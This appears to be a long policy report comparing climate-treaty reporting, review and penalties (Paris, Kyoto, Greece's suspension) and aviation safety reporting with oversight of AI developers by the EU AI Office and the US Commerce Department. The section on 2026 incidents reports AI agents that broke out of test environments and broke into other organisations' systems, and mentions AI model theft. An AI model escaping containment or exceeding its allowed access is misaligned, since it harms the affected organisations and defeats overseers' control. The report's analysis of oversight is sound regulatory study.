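The committee wrote to these countries, asked what was wrong and offered to consult with them. Some blamed a shortage of staff and money, the lack of a working inventory system, a change of government or armed conflict. The committee could point them to sources of help but had no power to extend the deadline. It also had no money for in-person meetings and held its consultations online.

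The number of countries with a missing report fell to 28 by October 2025 and 15 by March 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) of the committee. The UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) gives 14 in July, out of 119 countries that had to report. The committee's letters may have contributed to the fall, but late reports were already arriving before it sent any. Only one country completed its reports between March and July, so the remaining cases may be the hardest.

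The committee also handles late climate targets. In March 2026, 28 countries with a missing report or target had given it no information, despite several reminders. Its members disagreed about naming them and postponed the decision. In July, 12 countries had still not responded, and the committee postponed the decision again and invited them to a consultation in September. It eventually named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea in its annual report, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, a summary of reporting by Climate Home News.

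The number of countries that had not replied fell from 28 to three, which suggests that the prospect of publicity helped, although the committee also sent individual letters during these months. But a country could reply without submitting its report, and three of the four countries that consulted the committee in autumn 2025 still had unresolved cases the following July.

The committee opened 208 cases in 2025, most of them about targets, and C2ES counted roughly 59 still pending in August 2026. Governments have not been much firmer. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the main decision for the November 2026 climate summit, only "encourages" countries to submit their missing first reports as soon as possible.

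This patience is less risky in climate policy than it would be in AI, where a single missing report could concern the most capable model in existence. According to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), 137 countries had submitted a first report by October 2026, and these covered about 85% of global emissions. The missing countries therefore make a modest difference to the world total.

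Under the Paris Agreement, if a country's report is more than 12 months late, the secretariat must still arrange for the country to take part in the public question session. A similar rule would be useful in AI. It could require a developer that misses its deadline to answer questions on a fixed date, preferably within weeks.

### Why a bad report is harder to pursue than a missing one

The committee may consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a report and the reporting rules, but only if the country consents. It must base its work on the recommendations in the final review report and on the country's written comments. A country is therefore safer submitting a poor report than none. Putting submission ahead of quality was reasonable for a new system that needed every country to start reporting, but the countries with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse consent.

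The committee has not yet settled what "significant" and "persistent" mean. Before the March 2026 meeting, its members randomly divided 24 review reports among themselves for a trial analysis and concluded that they needed criteria. In May the lead reviewers called their own role in finding these criteria "critical", according to the UNFCCC record of their meeting. By July the committee had 43 review reports but still no criteria, and some members volunteered to continue the work before the next meeting.

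Persistent faults are hard to identify after only one round of reports. Committee members would like each review report to list the earlier recommendations that a country has not addressed, which would make repeated faults easy to find from the second round onwards.

An AI regulator could define "significant" and "persistent" before the first review. A fault could be significant if correcting it might change a legal duty or a conclusion about a danger. It could be persistent if it appears in two successive reports by the same developer, even about different models, or if the developer does not correct it within 60 days of the review. The regulator would have no reason to ask for the developer's consent.

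### What Kyoto reviewers could do

The Kyoto Protocol set developed countries binding targets for 2008 to 2012 and let them trade emission allowances. A country that underestimated its emissions would seem to have allowances to spare and could sell them. Governments therefore gave reviewers more power over the figures than reviewers have under the Paris Agreement.

The first power was the "adjustment". At the end of the review week, the team sent the country a list of potential problems, and the country had about six weeks to justify its figures or provide better ones. If it did neither, the team could calculate its own estimate and deliberately set it to the country's disadvantage. For a year that counted towards the target, this meant a higher figure, with a larger margin when the data were more uncertain.

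In an invented example, a country reports 2 million tonnes from landfills with no usable documentation. The reviewers estimate 3 million and add 12% for uncertainty, which makes 3.36 million. The country can avoid the extra 0.36 million by documenting a figure of 3 million itself. The rule was meant to make a careful estimate better for a country than an unexplained gap.

This is probably the most useful part of Kyoto for AI. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, leaves out the compute used to generate its private synthetic data, and refuses to provide the logs. The regulator estimates that the synthetic data took between 1 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP and uses the higher number. The total is then 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, and the developer can bring it down only by producing the logs. Similarly, a regulator could treat a model with no biological weapons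 test as if it had failed one. Either rule would need a legal basis.

The review team's other power was to refer a case to Kyoto's compliance committee. It did this by recording a "question of implementation" if a country failed to fix a breach of a mandatory rule during the review. The committee had a facilitative branch for advice and an enforcement branch for penalties. The enforcement branch could declare a country in non-compliance, demand a plan and suspend the country from emissions trading. It could also suspend a country if adjustments raised its emissions figure for a single year by more than 7%. A country that missed its target would lose 1.3 tonnes of future allowances for every tonne of excess emissions.

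The facilitative branch achieved little. In 2006 South Africa, on behalf of the developing countries, complained that 15 developed countries had not submitted a progress report. The branch could not agree on what to do about 13 of them.

### Greece and the later cases

The enforcement branch suspended a country for the first time in 2008, when it suspended Greece. A review team had visited Athens in April 2007, while Greece was moving the work of compiling its inventory from the National Observatory of Athens to the environment ministry and a team at the National Technical University. The reviewers doubted that the new staff had the necessary expertise and that Greece would be able to produce its next inventories on time.

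Their report, which included a question of implementation, reached the enforcement branch at the end of December. Greece asked for a hearing, which took place in March 2008, and argued that its new system was already working. The branch wanted a new review team to confirm this on site. On 17 April it declared Greece in non-compliance, suspended it from trading and gave it three months to submit a plan.

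Greece submitted the plan in July, and a review team visited in September. The branch asked for changes to the plan in October and restored Greece's trading rights on 13 November, about seven months after the suspension.

The branch judged whether Greece had the staff and procedures to produce reliable figures, so it never had to decide whether any figure was false. Inadequate staff or procedures are much easier to prove than a lie. An AI regulator could likewise penalise a developer for failing to keep training logs or test records, even if it cannot show that a particular result is wrong.

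The table lists all six countries that the branch suspended.

| Country | Suspension | Reinstatement | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 | National system for compiling the inventory |
| Croatia | November 2009 | February 2012 | Calculation of its emission allowance |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 | National system |
| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 | National system |
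| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 | National system |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 | National system |

Two other countries went before the branch, and neither lost its rights at the first hearing or over a missing system alone. Canada was late in setting up its registry for tracking allowances, but it had one by its 2008 hearing, and the branch dropped the case. Slovakia's 2012 case was partly a dispute about adjustments.

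### Whether the threat improved the data

The best evidence that the threat worked is that all of these countries except Croatia regained their rights within a year. Several had surplus allowances, left over from the collapse of heavy industry after 1990, and could not sell them during the suspension. A finance ministry that had ignored requests for more statisticians then had a good reason to pay for them.

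But Greece had begun to build its new system before the suspension, and the EU members also had to produce inventories under EU law, so these countries might have improved anyway, though perhaps more slowly. Reinstatement meant only that a country's system now met the rules, not that its total was right.

The Croatian case shows how a penalty can lead to a legal dispute. Croatia wanted to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions, which would have given it a larger allowance. It cited an earlier decision by governments under the climate convention, but the branch ruled that this decision did not apply to the Kyoto Protocol. Croatia appealed, withdrew the appeal in 2011 and regained its rights in 2012. The dispute lasted more than two years and did little to improve Croatia's data.

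Defensiveness in ordinary reviews is harder to observe, because nobody can count the problems that officials leave out for fear of a penalty. An official whose answer could lead to a suspension has reason to check it with a lawyer and volunteer nothing. Reviewers may also soften a finding if they know it will lead to a penalty.

The penalties mostly fell on countries with weak administration. Canada, a rich country on course to miss its target by a wide margin, avoided the consequences by announcing its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011. The threat of suspension probably got neglected statistical offices more staff and attention than a recommendation would have. The cases offer almost no evidence on deliberate misreporting, because none of the suspensions depended on proving it.

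### Whether a regulator may punish what a reviewer learns

The Paris committee may soon face a mild version of this problem. If it uses reviewers' recommendations to identify significant and persistent inconsistencies, countries will have a new reason to dispute every recommendation and say less during the review week.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, after the crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then started a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 because it has no power over pilots.

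A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of an incident. Analysts may call the reporter for details. They then date-stamp the part of the form that has the reporter's name and return it as proof of reporting. They also remove identifying details before the account enters a public database.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports in enforcement, apart from information about accidents and crimes. If it learns of the same violation from another source, such as radar, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if:

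- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

Confidentiality has similar limits. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names included.

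The system protects individuals who report voluntarily, whereas a Model Report is a company's own account of its work. There are also so few frontier developers that removing a company's name would do little to hide its identity. The closest AI equivalent would be a confidential channel for engineers who notice a mistake in a test or a report.

The waiver of penalties is easier to transfer to companies. Suppose that a developer discovers an honest error in a report it has already filed. With p again as the chance of detection and F as the fine, silence costs the developer p × F on average. If the regulator gives a discount d to companies that come forward, disclosure costs (1 − d) × F. Disclosure is cheaper only if

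d > 1 − p.

With a 10% chance of detection, the discount has to exceed 90%, so halving the fine would not be enough. This calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which could make either choice more expensive. A company could abuse a generous waiver by filing a false figure and correcting it once discovery looked likely, which is why the aviation rules have a deadline and exclude deliberate violations.

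A similar rule for AI could protect developers from penalties for honest errors they reveal when answering a reviewer. The regulator could still penalise a lie to the reviewer, a refusal to correct the report, or a violation it can prove from other sources. It should also be able to use any answer to prevent harm. If a developer admits during a review that its model gives real help with biological weapons, the regulator can waive the fine for late reporting and still stop the release.

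### Escalating in steps

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that regulators should choose between persuasion and punishment according to how a company responds. Their "enforcement pyramid" has persuasion at its base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, loss of the licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the company resists and comes back down when it cooperates. Most cases should be resolved by persuasion because companies know that resistance can lead to harsher penalties.

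Starting with a request helps a reviewer who cannot tell an honest error from a lie, because the company's response is evidence of which it was. A company that made a mistake will usually correct it, while one that is hiding something has more reason to delay or answer incompletely. But a company can also cooperate on everything except the result it wants to hide.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worry that regulators may become too friendly with the companies they deal with repeatedly. They propose giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to take action themselves. In AI, this would conflict with protecting trade secrets and keeping dangerous test details private, although a few groups with confidential access could fill the role.

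Another objection is that escalating step by step takes time. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) points out that a regulator may have to go straight to a severe measure when the risk is catastrophic. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back, so by the time a regulator has sent three warning letters, it could easily be too late to prevent harm. The regulator's first response should therefore depend on the possible damage as well as the company's attitude. The table shows how this might work.

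| Problem | First response | If the developer does not fix it | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Reminder and an offer of help | Publish the developer's name | Daily fine |
| Missing compute inputs | Question with a deadline | Use a deliberately high estimate | Fine, plus any duties that follow from the estimate |
| Missing test of a dangerous capability | Demand the test before release | Assume that the model has the capability | Ban on release |
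| Evidence of a deliberate falsehood | Order the developer to keep its records and send the case to investigators | Search for further evidence | Large fine or prosecution |

The middle column matters because a regulator may hesitate to use its strongest power. If its only serious penalty is banning a product that millions of people use, a developer may reasonably bet that the regulator will never impose it.

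### One office or two

The pyramid works most easily if one office both reviews reports and enforces the rules. Its staff remember whether a developer answered promptly last year, and they understand the technical details without a long handover. Developers also take their questions more seriously because the same office can enforce. Two separate offices would have to compete for the small number of people who understand frontier models.

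The argument against letting reviewers propose penalties is mostly about candour. If the person asking a question can also propose a fine, the developer's lawyers will write the answers. Reviewers may also be poor judges of their own findings, or hesitate to refer a company because doing so would end a good working relationship. Under the Kyoto Protocol, one group of experts therefore examined the reports and a different group decided on penalties after a hearing. But almost a year passed between the visit to Athens and the decision on Greece, and an AI developer could release several models in that time.

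Existing AI laws differ in who enforces them. The European Commission, whose AI Office reads Model Reports, has been able to fine developers since August 2026, while in California only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

A reasonable compromise is one agency with a review team, an enforcement team and a written rule for passing cases between them. Reviewers would have to refer a developer that missed a second deadline, refused to hand over records or appeared to have lied. Otherwise, they would keep its answers within the review team unless those answers revealed an immediate danger. The enforcement team would decide any penalty itself. If referral is compulsory in these cases, a developer gains nothing by pressing a friendly reviewer to overlook a case, and it knows before the review starts which answers could lead to a fine.

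## How the European Commission reviews reports from AI developers

The European Commission's AI Office reviews developers' reports and, since 2 August 2026, has also been able to prepare fines. In the twelve months before that date, developers had legal duties but faced no fines. That year is the closest thing so far to a trial of facilitative review for AI.

### What developers send to the AI Office

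The lightest duties apply even to models far below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of such models must publish a summary of their training content, and most must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office. The other documents in the table concern models with systemic risk.

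| Document | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Most providers of general-purpose models | When the AI Office asks for it |
| Notification | Providers of models with systemic risk | Within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that the model will reach it |
| Safety framework | Code of Practice signatories with such a model | Within five business days of adopting or changing it |
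| Model Report | The same signatories | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| Serious-incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |

The safety framework describes how a company will assess and reduce risks in all its most capable models. The Model Report covers one model.

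The notification may reach the AI Office months before the model's release. Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate. The run will pass the threshold on day 30, but the company knows this as soon as it settles the plan, so the two weeks start then.

The Model Report is due much later, when the model is released. The AI Office will therefore usually send its questions when customers are already using the model, which is too late to take away the gain from an early launch.

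Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 are also exempt from the rules until August 2027, according to answers published by the European Commission.

### A year of dialogue without fines

The Commission promised that its supervision would be collaborative, staged and proportionate. Its main method was the compliance dialogue, an informal technical exchange with one developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice". Officials use them to assess whether a company complies, answer its questions about the rules and try to improve how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, recalls the approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

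Signatories of the Code of Practice also meet the AI Office as a group. These meetings are useful for clarifying ambiguous rules, because every company hears the same answer, but they are poorly suited to discussing a company's worrying test result, because its rivals are present.

As in a Paris review, officials in the dialogues asked questions and could not punish anyone. But the Paris rules require a country to cooperate with its reviewers, whereas a developer could decline to answer the AI Office. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that requests for information and access to models would "become mandatory" only in August 2026.

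Independent experts also played little part. The scientific panel first met only shortly before the year ended, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The companies therefore spent most of the year talking to the regulator's own staff, who would soon be able to propose fines.

These differences make the year a poor test of the Paris model. If it went badly, the cause could equally be the lack of fines or the lack of a duty to answer.

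### What the year achieved

The best public evidence concerns the summary of training content, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that, in January 2026, leading commercial developers were slow to publish theirs, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had already completed detailed templates.

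In March an AI Office official said the larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The official also said the office would like companies to prepare more actively (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

By late August, more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the informal dialogues, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes them more loosely, as companies that had not published the summary *or* had not answered informal questions about copyright. Either way, after a year of persuasion, dozens of companies still had not published a basic document.

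Legal risk may explain this pattern better than lack of capacity. One purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders find out whether a company used their work, so a detailed summary could lead to a lawsuit, and the largest companies have the most to lose. Because there was no fine, a company that expected legal trouble had good reason to stay vague or publish nothing.

Some of the missing summaries may also not have been due yet, because older models have a later deadline. The figure of 30 is given without a total, so readers cannot tell whether it is a small minority of providers or most of them.

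The dialogues may have worked better with companies that took part. When the Commission sent its first formal requests, Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive one because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months. Officials presumably already had useful answers from these companies. Her account is the regulator's own view of its work, and it does not cover whether the companies' reports or models improved.

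### The powers behind the questions

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to back its questions with four legal powers.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs them for its work |
| 92 | Test a model, with its own staff or independent experts | The information it has is insufficient, or the panel has raised an alert about systemic risk |
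| 93 | Demand compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It has found a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Before acting under the first three articles, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the company can use a dialogue under Article 93 to offer commitments. The Commission may then make these legally binding and close the case. This step is more like a climate review than the others are, except that the Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments.

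Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the text of the law as of July 2026, the maximum fine for every offence is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. The 1% figure probably comes from the separate rules on AI systems, for which the Mondaq briefing gives the same two numbers.

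The two maximums are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while one with €5 billion could face €150 million. In the earlier invented example, a fine of $150 million was just enough to remove the incentive to conceal a bad result. The maximum could therefore deter such concealment by larger developers if they expect the Commission to impose it.

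The same maximum fine applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a company can be fined as much for misleading the AI Office as for the breach it was trying to hide. This is the most important difference from the Paris review.

### From testing a model to imposing a fine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. If officials decide to test a model, they can demand its weights, its source code and all the kinds of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging of their activity, so that it cannot learn which tests they ran. The Paris system does not provide for verification in this strict sense.

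The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The company under review may object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased.

The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can also see the evidence, with some protection for other companies' secrets. If the company challenges the fine, the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase it.

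The Commission can skip steps in its enforcement process. In an urgent case with a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and these may include keeping a model off the market. It needs only evidence that appears to show a breach. This partly answers the objection that stepwise enforcement is too slow for dangerous models.

The regulation also affects how freely a company can talk to the Commission. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years (longer if a court case is pending). Unlike the US aviation rules on pilots' reports, the regulation does not stop officials from using information from a dialogue in a later case.

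Officials can also learn about omissions from whistleblowers and from companies that build products on a general-purpose model. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel where those companies can complain about the model's provider. Either group can reveal a missing test result that no reviewer would think to ask about.

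### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026, which is almost certainly correct. The Mondaq briefing gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported on 26 August that the requests went out that week, as had Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to that weekend.

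There is similar confusion about whether companies had to reply. Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the EU's rules on AI *systems*, companies may ignore a "simple" request and must answer only a formal decision. The rules on *models* do not make this distinction. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, so companies had to reply despite the title.

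Euractiv adds that a company risks a fine only if it ignores a second request. That may be how the Commission plans to proceed, but Article 101 does not require a second request, so the Commission could fine a company for ignoring the first.

The requests covered two subjects. The first was safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
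- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions, like those in the OECD's voluntary questionnaire, mostly concern a company's practices. The answers alone would not reveal a bad test result that the company had left out of its Model Report.

The other questions, on copyright, went to the group of more than 30 companies with gaps in their summaries or answers. According to Mätzler, the requests also show that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether the rules apply to them, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

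Companies that sign the Code can expect easier treatment. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for more detailed information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Like the exemption for companies already in close dialogue, this easier treatment rewards openness without using fines. But officials also ask fewer formal questions of companies they trust, so a friendly but dishonest company would benefit too.

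### What the incidents revealed about reporting

The requests went out soon after a series of accidents. In July, agents built on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during tests.

The Commission took a firmer tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

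According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to the two companies because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. But the subjects Virkkunen listed at the time match those of the August questionnaires. Detailed questions about the incidents seem to have followed on 6 November.

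Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists that the AI Office wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which of them took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, but she said these gave the Commission no overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports.

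Part of the problem is that a company files an incident report only when it thinks something serious has happened. If it files nothing, there may have been no incident, or the company may have missed one or chosen not to report it. An annual table would help because a company would have to enter the number of times an agent left its test environment, or write "NO" (not occurring) or "NE" (not estimated). A false "NO" would be much easier to punish than a failure to file an incident report.

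Virkkunen's other explanation was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, even very rich developers have a capacity problem, in monitoring rather than in money or staff. By asking questions, reviewers can learn that a company has no records of what its agents did, but they can't reconstruct the missing records.

It is also unclear whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But the duty to notify can begin during training, and the Act's preamble says providers should reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. Virkkunen says companies must always report an incident. If a court disagreed, reporting escapes from pre-release tests would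 become voluntary, although those tests may give the earliest warning of a dangerous model.

By 9 November, every company had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. Virkkunen said a formal investigation was possible but did not say the Commission had decided to open one. The lack of a fine after three months is weak evidence of whether the Commission is willing to impose one. According to Christoph, the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining similar powers under the EU's Digital Services Act, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

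All the companies replied, which is still a modest success for compulsory questions, since many of them had apparently ignored informal ones. However, it is easier to get companies to reply than to get full and accurate answers from them.

### Why outsiders cannot judge the trial

Only the AI Office and the company concerned can check whether the company has addressed comments on its Model Report. The Code asks signatories to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and the AI Office does not publish its comments. Climate reviewers' findings are public, so anyone can read the one about Sweden's missing estimates and check whether the EU explains its method better next time.

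Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials found any serious faults during the year, whether the companies corrected them, or whether a company's second Model Report was better than its first. They also cannot tell whether a company that declined to answer had something to hide.

The Commission could publish some of this information without revealing trade secrets. For example, it could report how many Model Reports it received, how many questions it asked about each type of risk, how long companies took to answer and what share of the faults they corrected. With so few developers, it might have to combine the figures for a whole year.

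Even complete records would not show how the absence of fines affected the reports, because all developers came under the same rules on the same day and no comparable group faced fines from the start. Developers also knew that fines would be possible from August 2026. A company that wrote a careful report that spring may have done so because officials asked good questions, or to prepare for the possibility of fines.

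Comparing reports from before and after August 2026 would not show whether the threat of fines improved them, because embarrassment over the July incidents, in which agents broke into other companies' systems, could also lead to better reports. Comparing signatories with other developers would also be unfair, because companies chose whether to sign. Older models are exempt until 2027, but they differ too much from new ones to be a fair comparison.

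The Commission could still test the effect of its questions. In each Model Report, officials could randomly choose half of the less critical sections for detailed questions and later check whether those sections improved more than the other half. Ten reports with eight such sections each would give 40 sections in each group. The comparison would understate the benefit if companies applied what they learned from the questions to the whole report. It also could not measure the effect of fines, because the threat of fines would apply equally to both groups.

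## US federal reporting of training runs under the 2023 executive order

The US Bureau of Industry and Security sent AI developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, a year and a half before the EU's reporting duties took effect. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys industries important to defence. A new president revoked the executive order behind the survey a year later, while the bureau was still trying to turn the single survey into regular reporting.

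### What the order required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president find out whether American industry can supply the national defence. Because the act already existed, Congress did not have to vote on the requirement.

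The act gives officials much stronger powers than climate reviewers have, including the power to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, but the prison term might worry its managers.

The duty applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily become so. A company cannot be sure a model meets this definition before training and testing it, so the order used computation as a provisional test. The bureau later proposed changes.

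| What triggers a report | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, with links above 100 gigabits per second, in one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |

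A cluster at the reporting threshold would need about 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, it could carry out 10^26 operations in 33 days. The owner had to report the cluster's location and total computing power even if another company trained models on it. A reviewer could therefore have checked a developer's hardware estimate against the cluster owner's figures, a second source that climate reviewers rarely have.

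Model developers owed three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of "red-team" tests (structured attempts to find a system's flaws), and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. A developer that had never tested its model for biological risks therefore had no result to report.

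### How the proposed rule would have worked

The bureau sent its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau by email of any above-threshold training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and the bureau could repeat this step until nothing was missing. The company would then have seven days to answer any request for clarification, unless the bureau gave it longer. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter and could stop after doing so for seven quarters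 in a row.

A company that sent its notice on 15 April and received the questions the same day would have had to answer by 15 May, fill any gaps by 29 May and clarify its answers by 5 June. The bureau had no deadlines, so the process could have taken much longer. Even so, officials could have asked about a 90-day training run while it was still going on. In the EU, companies usually submit the Model Report only when they release the model.

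The rule settled one ambiguity in counting computation by specifying that a multiplication and an addition done in a single step would count as two operations. It left unclear whether computation from separate runs on the same model should be added together, because the order had counted all the computation used to train a model, while the rule referred to a "training run". If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for a first run and 3 × 10^25 for later fine-tuning, the model would be above the order's threshold, but the company could argue that neither run was above the rule's.

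The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about 42 working days, which is a small burden for companies that can afford such training runs.

The bureau did not estimate how long its staff would need to read the answers. If each company's answers took as long to review as a country's emissions inventory in Pulles's survey (83 to 150 working days), reviewing 15 companies would take about six to 11 full-time staff for a year.

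### Which steps of a review were missing

The bureau's staff would have checked the answers for gaps and asked about anything unclear, which is roughly what a climate review team does before and during its review week. The rule did not provide for most of the later steps in a climate review.

| Step | Paris review | Proposed US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Common format | Published rules and tables | Instructions sent to each company after its notice |
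| Check for gaps | Yes | Yes, with 14 days to correct them |
| Questions about the content | Yes | Yes, with 30 days to answer and seven for clarifications |
| Outside experts | A team drawn mostly from other governments | None |
| Written findings, with a chance to comment | Yes | None |
| Publication | Report and findings | None, unless the president decides that secrecy harms the national defence |
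| Follow-up on earlier findings | In the next review | None; companies would report only additions and changes |

Without written findings, a company could answer every question and never learn whether officials thought its tests were any good. Later officials would also have no list of faults to check the company's next answers against.

The survey's purpose explains some of these gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the information as vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but most of the reasons in its proposal concern the defence industry. For example, the information would help the government decide whether to support the development of certain models and whether a model is secure enough for military use. Officials can answer these questions without helping companies improve their reporting.

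There is a good argument for keeping the answers secret, because together they would have described how every leading American developer protected its weights, which would be very useful to a thief. The bureau asked the public for advice on how to store them. But it could have published the number of reports and the most common faults without revealing any developer's protections.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with the risks of AI, supported the rule but asked for fuller quarterly reports. Its submission, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), argued that these would give officials a more accurate picture of companies' red-teaming and safety practices. It also proposed a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips, which would both have given officials information beyond the companies' own answers.

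The rule was open to legal challenge because the Defense Production Act concerns industry's ability to supply the national defence, and a court might have doubted that this covered safety tests on a chatbot for the general public. The bureau devoted much of its proposal to military uses of AI, perhaps because it expected such a challenge. The order also faced the political objection that it would slow innovation, and the Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal it for that reason.

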